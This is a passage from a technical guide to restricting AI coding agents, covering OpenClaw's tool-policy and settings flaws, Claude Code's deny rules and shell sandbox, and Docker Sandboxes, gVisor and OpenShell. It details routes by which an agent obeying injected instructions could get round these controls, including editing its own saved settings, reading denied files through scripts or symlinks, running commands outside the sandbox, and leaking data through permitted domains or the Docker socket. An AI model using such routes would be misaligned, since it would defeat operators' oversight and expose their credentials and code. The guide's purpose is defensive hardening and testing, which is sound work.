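The model received every bundled tool, even those on a deny list, along with the tools left after filtering (the set *C* in the formula for combining policy layers). OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the entry for this flaw, includes tool profiles, allow and deny lists, owner-only restrictions, and sandbox and subagent policies among the rules that could fail.

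The strictest configuration for the reporting agent allows only `read`. If its operator had also set up a bundled MCP server with a tool for editing documentation, the agent could still have kept that tool. If the server ran on the host, the read-only mount in the container wouldn't have stopped its edits either.

OpenClaw added the extra tools itself, without an attack. They could do harm only if someone got the model to call one or the model called one by mistake. The flaw required a bundled tool source and a rule that should have blocked it. OSV classes the flaw as a local failure of agent policy, not a way for a stranger to take over the Gateway, which helps explain the medium rating.

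The operator would have had trouble noticing the problem because `openclaw sandbox explain` reports the configured rules, which were correct. The error was in the list of tools the model received.

OpenClaw now filters the bundled tools through the same layers before adding them. This gives the same result as filtering all the tools together, because each layer accepts or rejects a tool independently of the other tools. The fix also covers compaction, in which OpenClaw shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. Without it, a tool missing from normal runs could have reappeared during compaction.

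The July advisory in GitLab's database describes another MCP entry point, a separate path for bundled tools, that could fail to apply its own deny list for `exec` when it started a new session. The April fix covered only how OpenClaw builds the model's set of tools.

### The deny list that fell behind

In April 2026, OpenClaw's developers twice fixed the manually maintained deny list that was meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings through the `gateway` tool.

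Before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw's list of protected settings left out several groups, including those for the sandbox, plugins, MCP servers, file-system limits and the Gateway's login and encryption. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the entry for GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc, explains that a model following injected instructions could save changes to these settings if it had the `gateway` tool. The developers added the missing settings to the list. They also covered settings for individual agents and changes to single items within a list, since a model might otherwise have used either to change a protected setting.

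The longer list was still incomplete. Until version 2026.4.23, the model could change other settings that affected command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's policies. OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.23* (2026) notes that such changes survive a restart. One injected instruction could therefore have weakened the restrictions on every later session.

Only the owner could use the `gateway` tool, but owner-only rules do little to stop injected instructions. OSV kept the severity at high because this guard controlled whether the model could change the operator's saved settings.

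In OpenClaw 2026.4.23, the developers replaced the deny list with a fail-closed allow list. The model could then change only a few of its prompt and model settings, and the settings that control whether it must be mentioned before it answers in a group chat. OpenClaw refused any other change before the request reached the part of the Gateway that changes settings.

An allow list suits settings as well as tools because the model has no access to new ones until somebody reviews them. A developer who adds a feature may not know about a deny list elsewhere in the code, and the feature works normally even if nobody updates the list.

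The allow list can also be short, since an agent rarely has a good reason to change its own configuration. If the developers leave out a harmless setting, the owner sees a refusal and can make the change by hand. A similar list for bind mounts would be harder to maintain, because operators keep their projects in many folders.

An allow list can still fail if the program enforcing it misidentifies what it is checking. Suwansathit and colleagues count 77 advisories about OpenClaw's command policy, which is partly an allow list. In the cases they analyse in detail, OpenClaw checked a command's text, but the shell or the program it started interpreted that text differently. Settings are easier to check than commands because each has a fixed name and place in the configuration.

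The `openclaw` tool has since taken over changes to settings. It converts each request into one of a set of defined operations, and the host checks the requester's authority again just before carrying out the operation.

### Several routes to the same action

Three of the flaws arose because OpenClaw offered more than one way to do the same thing and the developers had put the check on only some of them.

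| Action | Route with the check | Route without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a file outside the workspace | File tools | Automatic image loading |
| Giving the model a tool | Core tools | Bundled MCP and LSP tools |
| Changing a sensitive setting | Settings on the deny list | Settings missing from the list |

The container flaw was different at first because OpenClaw had no check at all. The first fix then led to the same pattern, since it blocked one way to share a network but left another open.

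Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 OpenClaw advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and concluded that the program usually made its security decisions separately in each component. Their clearest example is a group of 13 advisories about chat services, in which OpenClaw recognised approved senders by names that other people could adopt instead of by permanent IDs. The developers had written a separate check for each service and repeated the mistake in many of them. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function would have prevented all 13.

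The large number of advisories doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than similar programs. The study has no comparison group, and OpenClaw had more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January, so it attracted many researchers. The study's evidence for the cause of the flaws is stronger, because it comes from the code changes that repaired them. The tool-policy and settings advisories, which appeared after the study's cut-off date, also fit its conclusion. So does a flaw, described in OSV's *OpenClaw*, that let a Gateway client use a chat command to change a sender list that only an administrator could edit directly.

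Because the checks were separate, smaller flaws could also add up to a larger one. A model that could change sandbox settings through `gateway` was more dangerous in versions that accepted any Docker option. The study describes three other flaws, none rated critical, that could be combined to gain control of the host from a tool call.

The paper recommends checking each request at the boundaries between components, using information about who made it, what was requested and where it came from. This would remove many duplicated checks because developers would write the rule only once, though they would still have to find every route that needs it. The change would not by itself have stopped the image flaw, because automatic loading would also have had to send its requests through the common check.

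### Updating and testing

Versions 2026.4.23 and later fix all four flaws, but the July advisory is a reason to install the current version rather than 2026.4.23. Operators who follow only CVE numbers could miss some fixes, since OSV's entry for the image-loading flaw doesn't list a CVE number.

After an update, an existing container keeps any dangerous mount until the operator recreates the container. Unsafe settings that a model saved through the `gateway` tool may also remain. After updating from a version before 2026.4.23, the operator should compare the configuration with a trusted copy, or read through it if there is none, and then run the security audit. OpenClaw recommends running the audit regularly, especially after a configuration change.

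OpenClaw advises denying `gateway` in the general deny list for any agent that reads material from strangers. Even before the fixes, this rule would have kept the model from changing settings through that tool. The rule is still worthwhile, but it gives little protection if the agent has a shell on the host, because the agent may be able to edit the configuration file directly.

Operators should also test each restriction on every route they know of. The following tests suit the reporting agent and use only harmless files and actions.

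| Restriction | Routes to test | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| No files outside the workspace | File tools, `image` tool, automatic image loading, shell if present | OpenClaw or the kernel refuses each attempt |
| No scheduled jobs | `cron`, the Gateway's HTTP address, subagents, shell if present | No new job appears |
| No unapproved tools | Core, MCP and LSP tools, in normal sessions and after compaction | The list sent to the model contains only approved tools |
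| No changes to settings | `gateway`, `openclaw`, file tools, shell if present | The configuration file stays the same |

Each test needs a comparison to show that it could have detected a failure. A model that can't interpret images will fail to describe a picture even if the workspace limit is broken. The operator can rule this out by first confirming that the model can describe the test image when it is inside the workspace. Similarly, if the MCP server isn't running, its tools will be missing whether or not the policy works.

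Repeating the tests after each update makes sense because the `image` tool needed a second fix to the same limit within weeks. But operators can test only the routes they know about, and few would have thought of automatic image loading before the advisory appeared. Leaving a private folder out of the container is safer than mounting it and relying on the workspace limit, because the image-loading flaw could expose only folders that the operator had mounted.

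## Claude Code's deny rules and shell sandbox

OpenClaw's tool rules match only a tool's name, so they can't allow one shell command and refuse another. Claude Code checks its permission rules before a tool runs, and these can also match a file path, the text of a command or a web domain. Claude Code also has a shell sandbox, in which the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command and every process it starts can reach.

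The permission rules cover every tool, but Claude Code can apply them only to the contents of the model's request. The sandbox limits what a shell command can do when it runs, but it doesn't cover the other tools. An operator who wants to keep the reporting agent away from a password file therefore needs both.

### Permission rules

A permission rule consists of a tool's name, often followed by a detail in parentheses, and goes in a deny, ask or allow list. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match regardless of how specific the rules are. According to Anthropic, denying `Bash(aws *)` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. An operator who needs an exception has to write narrower deny rules.

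The following settings deny one file, one command and one website.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(./.env)",
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "WebFetch(domain:example.com)"
    ]
  }
}
```

| Rule | Blocks | Does not block |
|---|---|---|
| `Read(./.env)` | Opening `.env` in the current folder | Opening a `.env` file in a subfolder |
| `Bash(git push *)` | Commands that begin with `git push` | A push with an option between `git` and `push` |
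| `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | Fetching pages from `example.com` | Fetching pages from `api.example.com` |

The file rule also stops the Edit and Write tools from changing the file. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that `Read(.env)`, without the `./`, covers subfolders as well, which suits a repository with several services.

In a deny rule, a path with one leading slash starts at a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule, not at the root of the file system. In a user's personal settings, for example, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects `~/.claude/secrets` but leaves the project's `secrets` folder readable. An absolute path needs two leading slashes.

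Claude Code matches the command rule against the command's text. It ignores some common prefixes, such as `timeout 30`, and a deny rule still matches if the command sets a variable first. But the rule doesn't match a program the model calls by its full path or starts through a second shell. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule will stop most accidental pushes, but the operator has to cut off the network or withhold the credentials Git needs to stop deliberate ones.

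The network rule controls WebFetch, the built-in tool for loading web pages. Denying `WebFetch` without a domain removes that tool but doesn't affect which websites shell commands can reach.

### The shell sandbox

The sandbox is off by default. A user can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or by setting `sandbox.enabled` to `true`. On Linux, Claude Code builds it with bubblewrap, which creates namespaces much like those of a container, and socat, which relays network traffic. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. There is no version for native Windows.

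Sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold credentials. They can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the host name of each connection against a list of permitted hosts that starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally asks the user or, in auto mode, consults a classifier, a separate model that reviews actions.

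Programs that ignore the proxy settings, such as most database drivers, can't connect even to a permitted host. The error looks like a network fault, so an operator might take the whole program out of the sandbox.

The sandbox also stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, hooks and similar files, even inside the working folder. Anthropic says no allow rule can lift this protection. In OpenClaw, by contrast, an agent with a shell on the host may be able to edit its own policy.

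The default write access is too broad for the reporting agent because its working folder is the repository. The operator could deny `Edit(/src/**)` in the project's settings, which would stop both the file tools and sandboxed commands from changing the source code.

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without asking for approval, on the grounds that the sandbox limits the damage. Except in plan mode, it also skips a rule that asks before every Bash command. Deny rules still apply, as do ask rules for particular commands. A sandboxed command can therefore change project files without approval, even if the Edit tool would need approval to do so. Users who want to review each command can choose the "regular permissions" mode.

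The next table compares what the two mechanisms can check.

| Action | Permission rules | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The Read tool opens a file | Path | Nothing |
| `cat` opens a file | Command and path | Path |
| A Python script opens a file | Command only | Path |
| WebFetch loads a page | Domain | Nothing |
| `curl` loads a page | Command only | Host name |
| The model calls a tool from a local MCP server | Tool name | Nothing |
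| Claude Code runs a hook | Nothing | Nothing |

Local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. To restrict them too, the operator has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, which is Anthropic's separate package of the same sandbox.

### A denied .env file

Suppose the reporting agent's repository contains a `.env` file with a database password, and the operator has denied `Read(./.env)`. Whether this rule blocks the agent depends on how it tries to open the file.

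| Attempt | Sandbox off | Sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Read tool | Refused | Refused |
| `cat .env` | Refused | Refused |
| Recursive `grep` through the folder | Can open the file | Refused |
| Python script | Can open the file | Refused |
| Python script that the operator has excluded from the sandbox | Can open the file | Can open the file |

When a deny rule covers `.env`, Claude Code refuses `cat .env` because it recognises `cat` and several other file commands and checks the paths passed to them. Anthropic's current documentation lists `cat` among the commands the rule covers. Freitag, who tested an earlier version, warned that `cat` could still read a denied file after the usual prompt.

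A recursive search command doesn't contain the file's name, so the permission check has nothing to match. Similarly, if the model asks to run `python3 report.py`, the command shows Claude Code the script's name but not the files the script opens. Without a sandbox, the script can print the password, which the model then receives as ordinary output. A person may still get a prompt before the script runs.

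When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the denied path to the files that the operating system blocks shell commands from accessing. The script starts normally but gets an error when it tries to open `.env`.

The sandbox's own `denyRead` setting, by contrast, blocks shell commands but not the Read tool. If the operator had listed `.env` only there, the Python script would fail, but the Read tool could still open the file. A `Read` deny rule is therefore the better choice for any file that no tool should open. The University of Vermont gives its users similar advice and recommends putting such a rule in managed settings, which administrators control and users can't override.

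Blocking access to `.env` doesn't protect a password that is already in the environment. Many developers load `.env` into their terminal, and sandboxed commands inherit those variables by default. The `sandbox.credentials` setting can remove the variables an operator lists. It can also give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value on requests to permitted hosts.

To mask part of a file, the operator supplies a pattern that matches the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file readable and unmasked. This is convenient when the secret is sometimes absent, but setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` is safer for a file that might contain a secret in another format.

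### How Claude Code merges the two sets of rules

Claude Code combines its permission rules and sandbox settings into one set of limits for shell commands. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists most of these settings.

| Limit on shell commands | Widened by | Narrowed by |
|---|---|---|
| Files they can read | `allowRead` | `Read` deny rules, `denyRead`, denied credential files |
| Files they can write | `Edit` allow rules, `allowWrite`, added folders | `Edit` deny rules, `denyWrite`, built-in protected paths |
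| Hosts they can contact | `WebFetch(domain:…)` allow rules, `allowedDomains` | `WebFetch(domain:…)` deny rules, `deniedDomains` |

An allow rule meant for one tool can widen the sandbox's network access. If an operator allows `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` so that the agent can read documentation, every sandboxed command can also contact `github.com`. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a host has the same effect, because Claude Code saves the choice as a WebFetch rule. An operator who wants to allow only the tool can allow `WebFetch` without a domain, which leaves the sandbox's list of allowed domains unchanged but lets the tool fetch from any site.

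When two read settings overlap, the one with the narrower path now applies. An operator can block the whole home folder and reopen the project inside it. The University of Vermont's guide, updated in August 2026, still gives the older rule that `allowRead` always takes precedence. Under that rule, reopening the project would presumably also have reopened a denied `.env` file inside it. Operators whose settings overlap this way should test them by asking Claude to open a dummy file with a Python command.

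Claude Code also merges lists from different settings files, so a project's settings can add to a user's. An unattended job may not load all of these files. Anthropic suggests starting Claude Code with `--setting-sources user` in a repository that somebody else wrote, to ignore the repository's settings. But this option also drops the project's `Read` deny rules from the sandbox. If a script produces the weekly report this way, the rule for `.env` belongs in the user's settings or in managed settings.

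### Running the sandbox inside a container

Anthropic's hardened container runs all of Claude Code inside it, but an operator may also want to isolate the shell commands from Claude Code. On Linux, this means running bubblewrap inside Docker, which often fails.

Bubblewrap needs to mount a fresh copy of `/proc`, where Linux lists information about running processes. An ordinary container doesn't have permission to do that, so each sandboxed command fails with a `/proc` mount error. Bubblewrap also needs to create user namespaces, which are restricted by Docker's default seccomp profile and by the default AppArmor policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later.

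The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting avoids the first problem by giving commands the container's existing `/proc`. The commands can then see information about other processes in the container, which can include command lines that sometimes contain a password. Anthropic says the setting "considerably weakens security" and recommends it only when the outer container already provides the isolation the operator needs.

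Anthropic's hardened container meets that condition. Even if the inner sandbox leaks process information, the commands still can't reach the host's files. A container doesn't meet the condition if it uses the host's network, contains the user's whole home folder or has access to the Docker socket, and the operator should fix that container first.

Giving the container extra privileges so that the full sandbox can start would usually be a poor trade. The shell commands would get a stronger inner sandbox, but Claude Code, its MCP servers and its hooks would run in a weaker container. For the reporting agent, the outer container alone may be enough, because no tool can read `.env` if the operator leaves it out of the container.

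If the inner sandbox fails to start, every command could end up running outside it while the settings still show it as enabled. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. People often use containers for `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips approval prompts, and in that mode the second attempt runs automatically.

### Commands that run outside the sandbox

By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported. Debian's slim image contains neither bubblewrap nor socat, and OpenClaw's recipe doesn't add them, so Claude Code in either image would run its shell commands unsandboxed even with `sandbox.enabled` set to `true`. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code stop at startup instead.

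A separate setting controls whether Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, which asks before most actions, the user normally gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed" before the retry, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. An operator might allow `Bash(curl *)` because the sandbox limits which hosts curl can reach, without realising that the rule also lets curl run outside the sandbox, where it can reach any host. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns retries off.

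Operators can also deliberately exclude commands from the sandbox with `excludedCommands`. Some programs, including Docker's command-line program, don't work inside it. An excluded command has the user's full access to files and the network, so how much an exclusion allows depends on what the program can do. The entry `docker *` covers everything Docker can do, including mounting any host folder in a new container. Anthropic suggests narrower patterns such as `docker compose *`, but that is still risky because Docker Compose follows instructions in a file that Claude may be able to edit.

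Any exclusion for Python or for a script in the working folder has the same problem, because Claude could write new code to the script and then run it outside the sandbox. If a program only needs one more folder or host, it is better to add the folder to `allowWrite` or the host to `allowedDomains`.

Claude Code runs a chain of commands outside the sandbox only if every command in it matches an exclusion entry, so `npm ci && docker compose build` stays in the sandbox unless `npm ci` is also excluded. An excluded command also stays in the sandbox if it redirects its output to a file.

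Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file named `sandbox-probe` in the home folder with `touch`. The command should fail unless the operator has made that folder writable. Typing the command at Claude Code's `!` prompt doesn't reliably test the sandbox, because commands entered there usually run outside it.

### Broad domains and the Docker socket

An agent restricted to a list of permitted domains may still be able to leak data through one of them. For example, `github.com` hosts projects from millions of people, so an agent that can contact it may be able to send source code to an account the operator doesn't control. Removing GitHub credentials from the sandbox makes this harder.

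The proxy also relies on the host name that the program supplies, and by default it doesn't decrypt the connection to check that name. Where many sites share servers, a program may be able to name a permitted site and reach another. Operators who need a stronger limit can supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Claude Code's domain lists don't apply to that proxy's traffic, so operators have to set up the filtering in the proxy itself.

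The reporting agent doesn't need the internet to find missing tests. If its operator leaves `allowedDomains` empty and sets `strictAllowlist` to `true`, Claude Code refuses connections to unlisted hosts instead of asking for permission. These settings cover only shell commands, so the operator should also deny WebFetch and WebSearch.

A program can also escape the sandbox through a Unix socket, a connection between programs on the same machine. The `allowUnixSockets` setting permits particular sockets, and adding the Docker socket effectively gives commands control of the host, as it does in OpenClaw. On Linux, leaving the Docker socket off the list may not be enough, because Claude Code needs a seccomp filter to block Unix sockets and the filter is optional. Without it, a command might be able to use the Docker socket if the user's account can. The `/sandbox` panel shows whether the filter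 is missing.

### Managed settings and what users can change

Companies can use managed settings to require the sandbox on every developer's machine. Anthropic gives this configuration:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The second setting makes Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox is unavailable, and the third stops it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Neither turns the sandbox on, so the configuration also needs `enabled`. Claude Code won't start with this configuration on native Windows, so the company has to move those users to a supported environment or exempt their machines.

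Developers can't override these three values. They can still extend many of the lists, because Claude Code merges lists from different files.

| Setting | Can a developer loosen it? | How to prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Managed deny rules | Not through settings | Already fixed |
| `allowedDomains` | Yes | Set `allowManagedDomainsOnly` |
| `allowRead` | Yes | Set `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` |
| `filesystem.disabled` | Yes | Configure `sandbox.filesystem` in managed settings |
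| `allowWrite` | Yes | No managed-only lock |
| `excludedCommands` | Yes | No managed-only lock |

The lack of a lock on the last two is less serious because developers can already run any command in a terminal. The sandbox is useful mainly against the agent's mistakes and injected instructions. But an exclusion that a developer added for one project also applies to the agent in every later project, so companies should review these lists from time to time.

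Settings in a repository are more dangerous, since a stranger may have written them. With the managed configuration above, Claude Code ignores repository settings that loosen the sandbox, including excluded commands and extra writable folders. This requires version 2.1.285 or later. In earlier versions, repository settings could re-enable retries that a user had disabled in personal settings.

Two other features can weaken the deny rules or the protection of the settings files. The first is `bypassPermissions` mode, which removes the permission prompt before the file tools write to Claude Code's settings folder. Those tools run outside the sandbox, so they could change files that a sandboxed command can't. Administrators can disable this mode with `disableBypassPermissionsMode`.

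The second is mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. An individual user who relies on deny rules should therefore install mods only from people they would trust with their whole account.

### Repaired defects

Like OpenClaw, Claude Code has had flaws in which correct settings didn't take effect. One involved symbolic links, file-system entries that point to another file. Claude Code compared a deny rule with the path the model had requested, but not with the file the link led to. If `notes.txt` was a link to a denied `.env` file, Claude Code could read the password through `notes.txt`. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) rates this flaw, CVE-2025-59829, as low severity, at 2.3 out of 10. According to OSV (2025),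 Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.120, which users with automatic updates received automatically.

Claude Code now blocks a file if a deny rule matches either the requested path or the file that path links to. An allow rule applies only if it matches both. Until version 2.1.268, though, a deny rule that named a linked folder didn't apply when the model used the folder's real location. On a Mac, for example, a rule for `/etc` didn't cover the same files under `/private/etc`.

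Because of CVE-2025-66479, the sandbox treated an empty list of permitted domains as no restriction, so an operator who left the list empty to cut off the network left it open instead. In current versions of Claude Code, an empty list pre-approves no hosts. Some of OpenClaw's allow lists treat an empty list as no restriction by design, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code allows hosts that aren't on the list, so an empty list can still leave the network open. This is documented behaviour, and setting `strictAllowlist` or `allowManagedDomainsOnly` prevents it. To check either case, an operator can ask Claude to load a harmless web page with curl while the list is empty.

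Since version 2.1.284, the proxy has refused to connect to local addresses by default, including the one from which cloud servers get their credentials. Before that, it connected to whatever address a permitted host name resolved to, even one on the user's own machine.

Earlier versions also didn't always apply deny rules to compound commands, which join several commands in one line. For example, the rule against `git push` must also block `cd app && git push`. Claude Code now splits the line and blocks it if a deny rule matches any part, including a part inside a loop or a nested command. Allow rules approve the line without a prompt only if every part is allowed or read-only. If Claude Code can't fully analyse a command, it asks for approval in Manual mode instead of treating the command as read-only.

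Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify which version introduced this handling of compound commands, so operators should run a current version and test a chained command that their rules should deny. They should also keep the sandbox on, because splitting commands correctly doesn't reveal what a script will do.

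## Docker Sandboxes, gVisor and OpenShell: limits enforced outside the agent's container

Claude Code's shell sandbox and OpenClaw's containers both rely on the host's kernel to block forbidden actions. If a command exploits a flaw in that kernel, the read-only mounts, dropped capabilities and system-call filters can all fail at once, even if the operator configured them correctly.

Docker Sandboxes and gVisor address this by putting another kernel between the agent and the host. NVIDIA's OpenShell mainly addresses a different weakness by moving the policy out of the agent program and into a separate one. Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, can also apply its own rules to agents that manage other software on it.

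### The shared kernel

Containers on a machine share its kernel, while each virtual machine has its own kernel and a hypervisor divides the hardware among them. In its advice to device designers, MITRE says containers generally provide weaker isolation than virtual machines because a kernel typically exposes more to attack than a hypervisor. According to course notes from Rutgers University, an attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still controls only that virtual machine.

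The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance in February 2024 on building container images from trusted software, running containers securely, protecting the data they can reach and using them on cloud platforms (LexisNexis, 2024). These measures make hostile code less likely to get into a container, but containers still share the host's kernel. The advice about trusted software also suits agents less well than ordinary applications, because an agent can write and run new programs long after the operator has approved the image. An older British guide, *Cloud Security Guidance Separation*, describes a hypervisor as the usual barrier between a cloud provider's customers.

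For the reporting agent, a writable mount or a forgotten sandbox mode is more likely than a kernel exploit, so the operator should correct the mounts and sandbox mode first. A second kernel is more useful for an agent that runs code from strangers, such as the test suite of an unfamiliar project.

### A virtual machine for each agent

A Docker Sandbox is a small virtual machine, or microVM, rather than an ordinary container, and the agent works inside it. *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, the University of Cambridge's guide for its software engineers, explains that a hostile program would first have to break out of virtualisation enforced by the hardware. The kernel flaws behind past container escapes don't help it do that.

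The microVM has its own Docker daemon, the background program that builds and starts containers. An agent that needs Docker to run a project's tests can use this daemon instead of the host's Docker socket.

MicroVMs also make it safer to install packages, because an agent that becomes root inside one controls only that virtual machine. Network access is still dangerous because the agent could send the source code elsewhere.

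Docker (2026) describes how to run all of OpenClaw, including the Gateway, in a microVM. Many of the configuration errors in earlier sections would then do less damage. For example, if the operator forgets to set OpenClaw's sandbox mode, commands run on the Gateway's machine, which is now the microVM. The agent may still be able to change OpenClaw's deny rules, because the settings are also inside the microVM. An operator should therefore rely on the limits Docker applies from outside.

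One of those limits is a network proxy on the host machine. It can block connections to servers the operator hasn't permitted. It also keeps the model's API key out of the sandbox, as does the proxy Anthropic recommends.

Docker's example also shows how an exception can be too broad. The example uses a language model that runs on the host, so the operator has to let the microVM contact `localhost`, the host's name for itself. The model listens on port 12434, but the example's command doesn't specify a port, so the exception may also cover other services on the host. An operator who uses a cloud model doesn't need the exception and should leave it out.

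### A blocked request at Cambridge

The Cambridge guide comes from a trial among the university's DevOps leads, who call it provisional. They start each sandbox on the Balanced network profile, which permits common development services and blocks everything else. Engineers then add the domains each project needs.

Suppose the reporting agent's project keeps its testing rules on a separate documentation site. The sandbox blocks the agent's request to load them because neither the profile nor the project's list includes that domain. The engineer runs `sbx policy log` to see what the sandbox blocked and why. If the request is legitimate, the engineer can permit the domain with `sbx policy allow network <domain>`. Switching to an open profile would also fix the error, but it would let the agent contact any website.

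The log can't show whether an injected instruction prompted the request. A blocked connection to a project's own documentation is probably harmless, but one to an unknown file-sharing site is a reason to check what the agent had just read.

Cambridge prefers to record lasting exceptions in a "kit", a small YAML file stored with the project's code. A colleague then sees each new domain in a merge request, whereas exceptions added by command accumulate unseen on one engineer's computer. This is a good arrangement, but the agent can normally change the folder that holds the kit. If an engineer starts the next sandbox from that folder before anyone has reviewed it, the sandbox might load a domain that the agent added. Taking the kit from the reviewed branch would be safer.

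The Balanced profile is also broader than the reporting agent needs, so the agent's operator could choose a stricter one that allows little more than the connection to the model.

### gVisor's separate kernel

gVisor takes a middle course between a container and a virtual machine. It runs a kernel of its own as an ordinary program on the host, and this kernel answers the container's system calls. gVisor still makes some calls to the host's kernel, but far less of that kernel is exposed to the agent.

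Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, expects gVisor to slow down programs that make many system calls, but doesn't measure by how much. It could slow the reporting agent's searches of a large repository, because the agent has to open thousands of small files. The agent runs only once a week, so the delay would hardly matter. An agent that compiles software all day has more reason to consider Kata Containers, which run each group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine.

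Kubernetes' *OpenClaw Sandbox Example* runs OpenClaw under gVisor. The configuration also drops all capabilities and uses an unprivileged account, since gVisor doesn't replace those settings. On Google's Kubernetes service, OpenClaw needs machines that the operator has set up to support gVisor. If there are none, Kubernetes leaves it waiting indefinitely instead of running it in an ordinary container.

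In the example, `kubectl port-forward`, the Kubernetes command that connects an engineer's computer to a program in the cluster, doesn't work under gVisor because gVisor's kernel and the host kernel have separate network software. OpenClaw opens its port in gVisor's network software, but the command tries to reach it through the host kernel's. The engineer has to connect another way, since switching off gVisor would make the command work but remove its protection.

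Two other details of the example could catch an operator out:

- The example puts the model provider's API key in an environment variable, and gVisor doesn't hide secrets inside the container from the agent's commands.
- A running sandbox keeps a copy of its original settings. Changing the template has no effect on it, and a new sandbox may come from a pool that Kubernetes prepared before the change. The operator has to delete the sandbox, the pool and the template together, which also deletes the stored workspace.

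According to Podala Narasimha, Google offers managed gVisor sandboxes and Microsoft offers managed Kata sandboxes. Amazon has no equivalent, so its customers have to install and patch the isolation software themselves.

### Where OpenShell enforces its policy

OpenShell is an open-source program that runs agents under a written policy that covers files, processes, the network and access to models. NVIDIA lists Claude Code and OpenClaw among the agents OpenShell can run.

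The operator writes the policy in a YAML file and sends it to OpenShell's gateway, which is unrelated to OpenClaw's Gateway and normally runs outside the sandbox. The gateway only stores and delivers the policy. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* explains that a program called the supervisor enforces it inside each sandbox. The supervisor starts first, fetches the policy and then launches the agent as a restricted process. OpenShell therefore enforces its limits outside the agent program, but not necessarily outside the agent's container.

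OpenShell doesn't give the agent a separate kernel by default. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, if the operator doesn't choose a driver, OpenShell uses Kubernetes, Podman or Docker, whichever it finds first. It uses microVMs only if the operator selects the `vm` driver. With ordinary containers, a program that took over the host's kernel could presumably defeat the supervisor as well.

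| System | Kernel that answers the agent | Network limit | File limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | A separate one in a microVM | Proxy with a list of domains | Only the folders the operator shares |
| gVisor | gVisor's own, running on the host's | None of its own; the cluster's rules apply | The container's ordinary mounts |
| OpenShell with Docker or Podman | The host's | Supervisor's proxy, which checks the host, port and program | Lists of readable and writable paths |
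| OpenShell with `vm` | A separate one in a microVM | The same proxy | The same lists |

The following policy suits a version of the reporting agent that also reads GitHub's list of open issues to check whether someone has already promised to write the missing tests. The repository is at `/workspace`.

```yaml
version: 1
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /proc, /dev/urandom, /workspace]
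  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp, /dev/null]
network_policies:
  open_issues:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
```

The file lists work through Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. Any path the policy doesn't list is inaccessible. A Python script can therefore read the source code but can't change it or open a password file elsewhere in the container.

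The network section lets only curl connect to GitHub's API. The supervisor's proxy uses the kernel's record of each connection to identify the program that made it. The proxy also stores a fingerprint of the program's file and refuses the program's connections if the file later changes. Programs can't avoid the proxy by ignoring their proxy settings, because the sandbox's network connects only to the proxy. The `read-only` setting permits only the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally don't change anything.

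An operator can change the network rules while the agent works, but has to recreate the sandbox to change the file lists.

### OpenShell settings that weaken the policy

Several of OpenShell's defaults favour keeping the agent running over enforcing every rule. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the defaults and stricter alternatives.

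| Setting | Default | Effect of the default | Stricter value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `enforcement` | `audit` | Logs a forbidden request but still forwards it | `enforce` |
| `protocol` | Not set | Checks the host, port and program, but not the request | `rest`, `graphql` or `websocket` |
| `compatibility` | `best_effort` | Starts without file limits if the kernel can't apply them | `hard_requirement` |
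| `enableUserNamespaces`, on Kubernetes | Off | Root in the container has root's ID on the host | `true` |

The first default, audit mode, is the easiest to misread. The proxy still blocks hosts that aren't in the policy, so a quick test with an unlisted website would show it being blocked. But if the agent sends a forbidden request to a permitted host, the proxy logs the violation and lets the request through. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode so that an incorrect rule doesn't interrupt the agent's work, then switching to `enforce` after checking the logs. If the operator forgets to switch, the proxy will keep letting these requests through.

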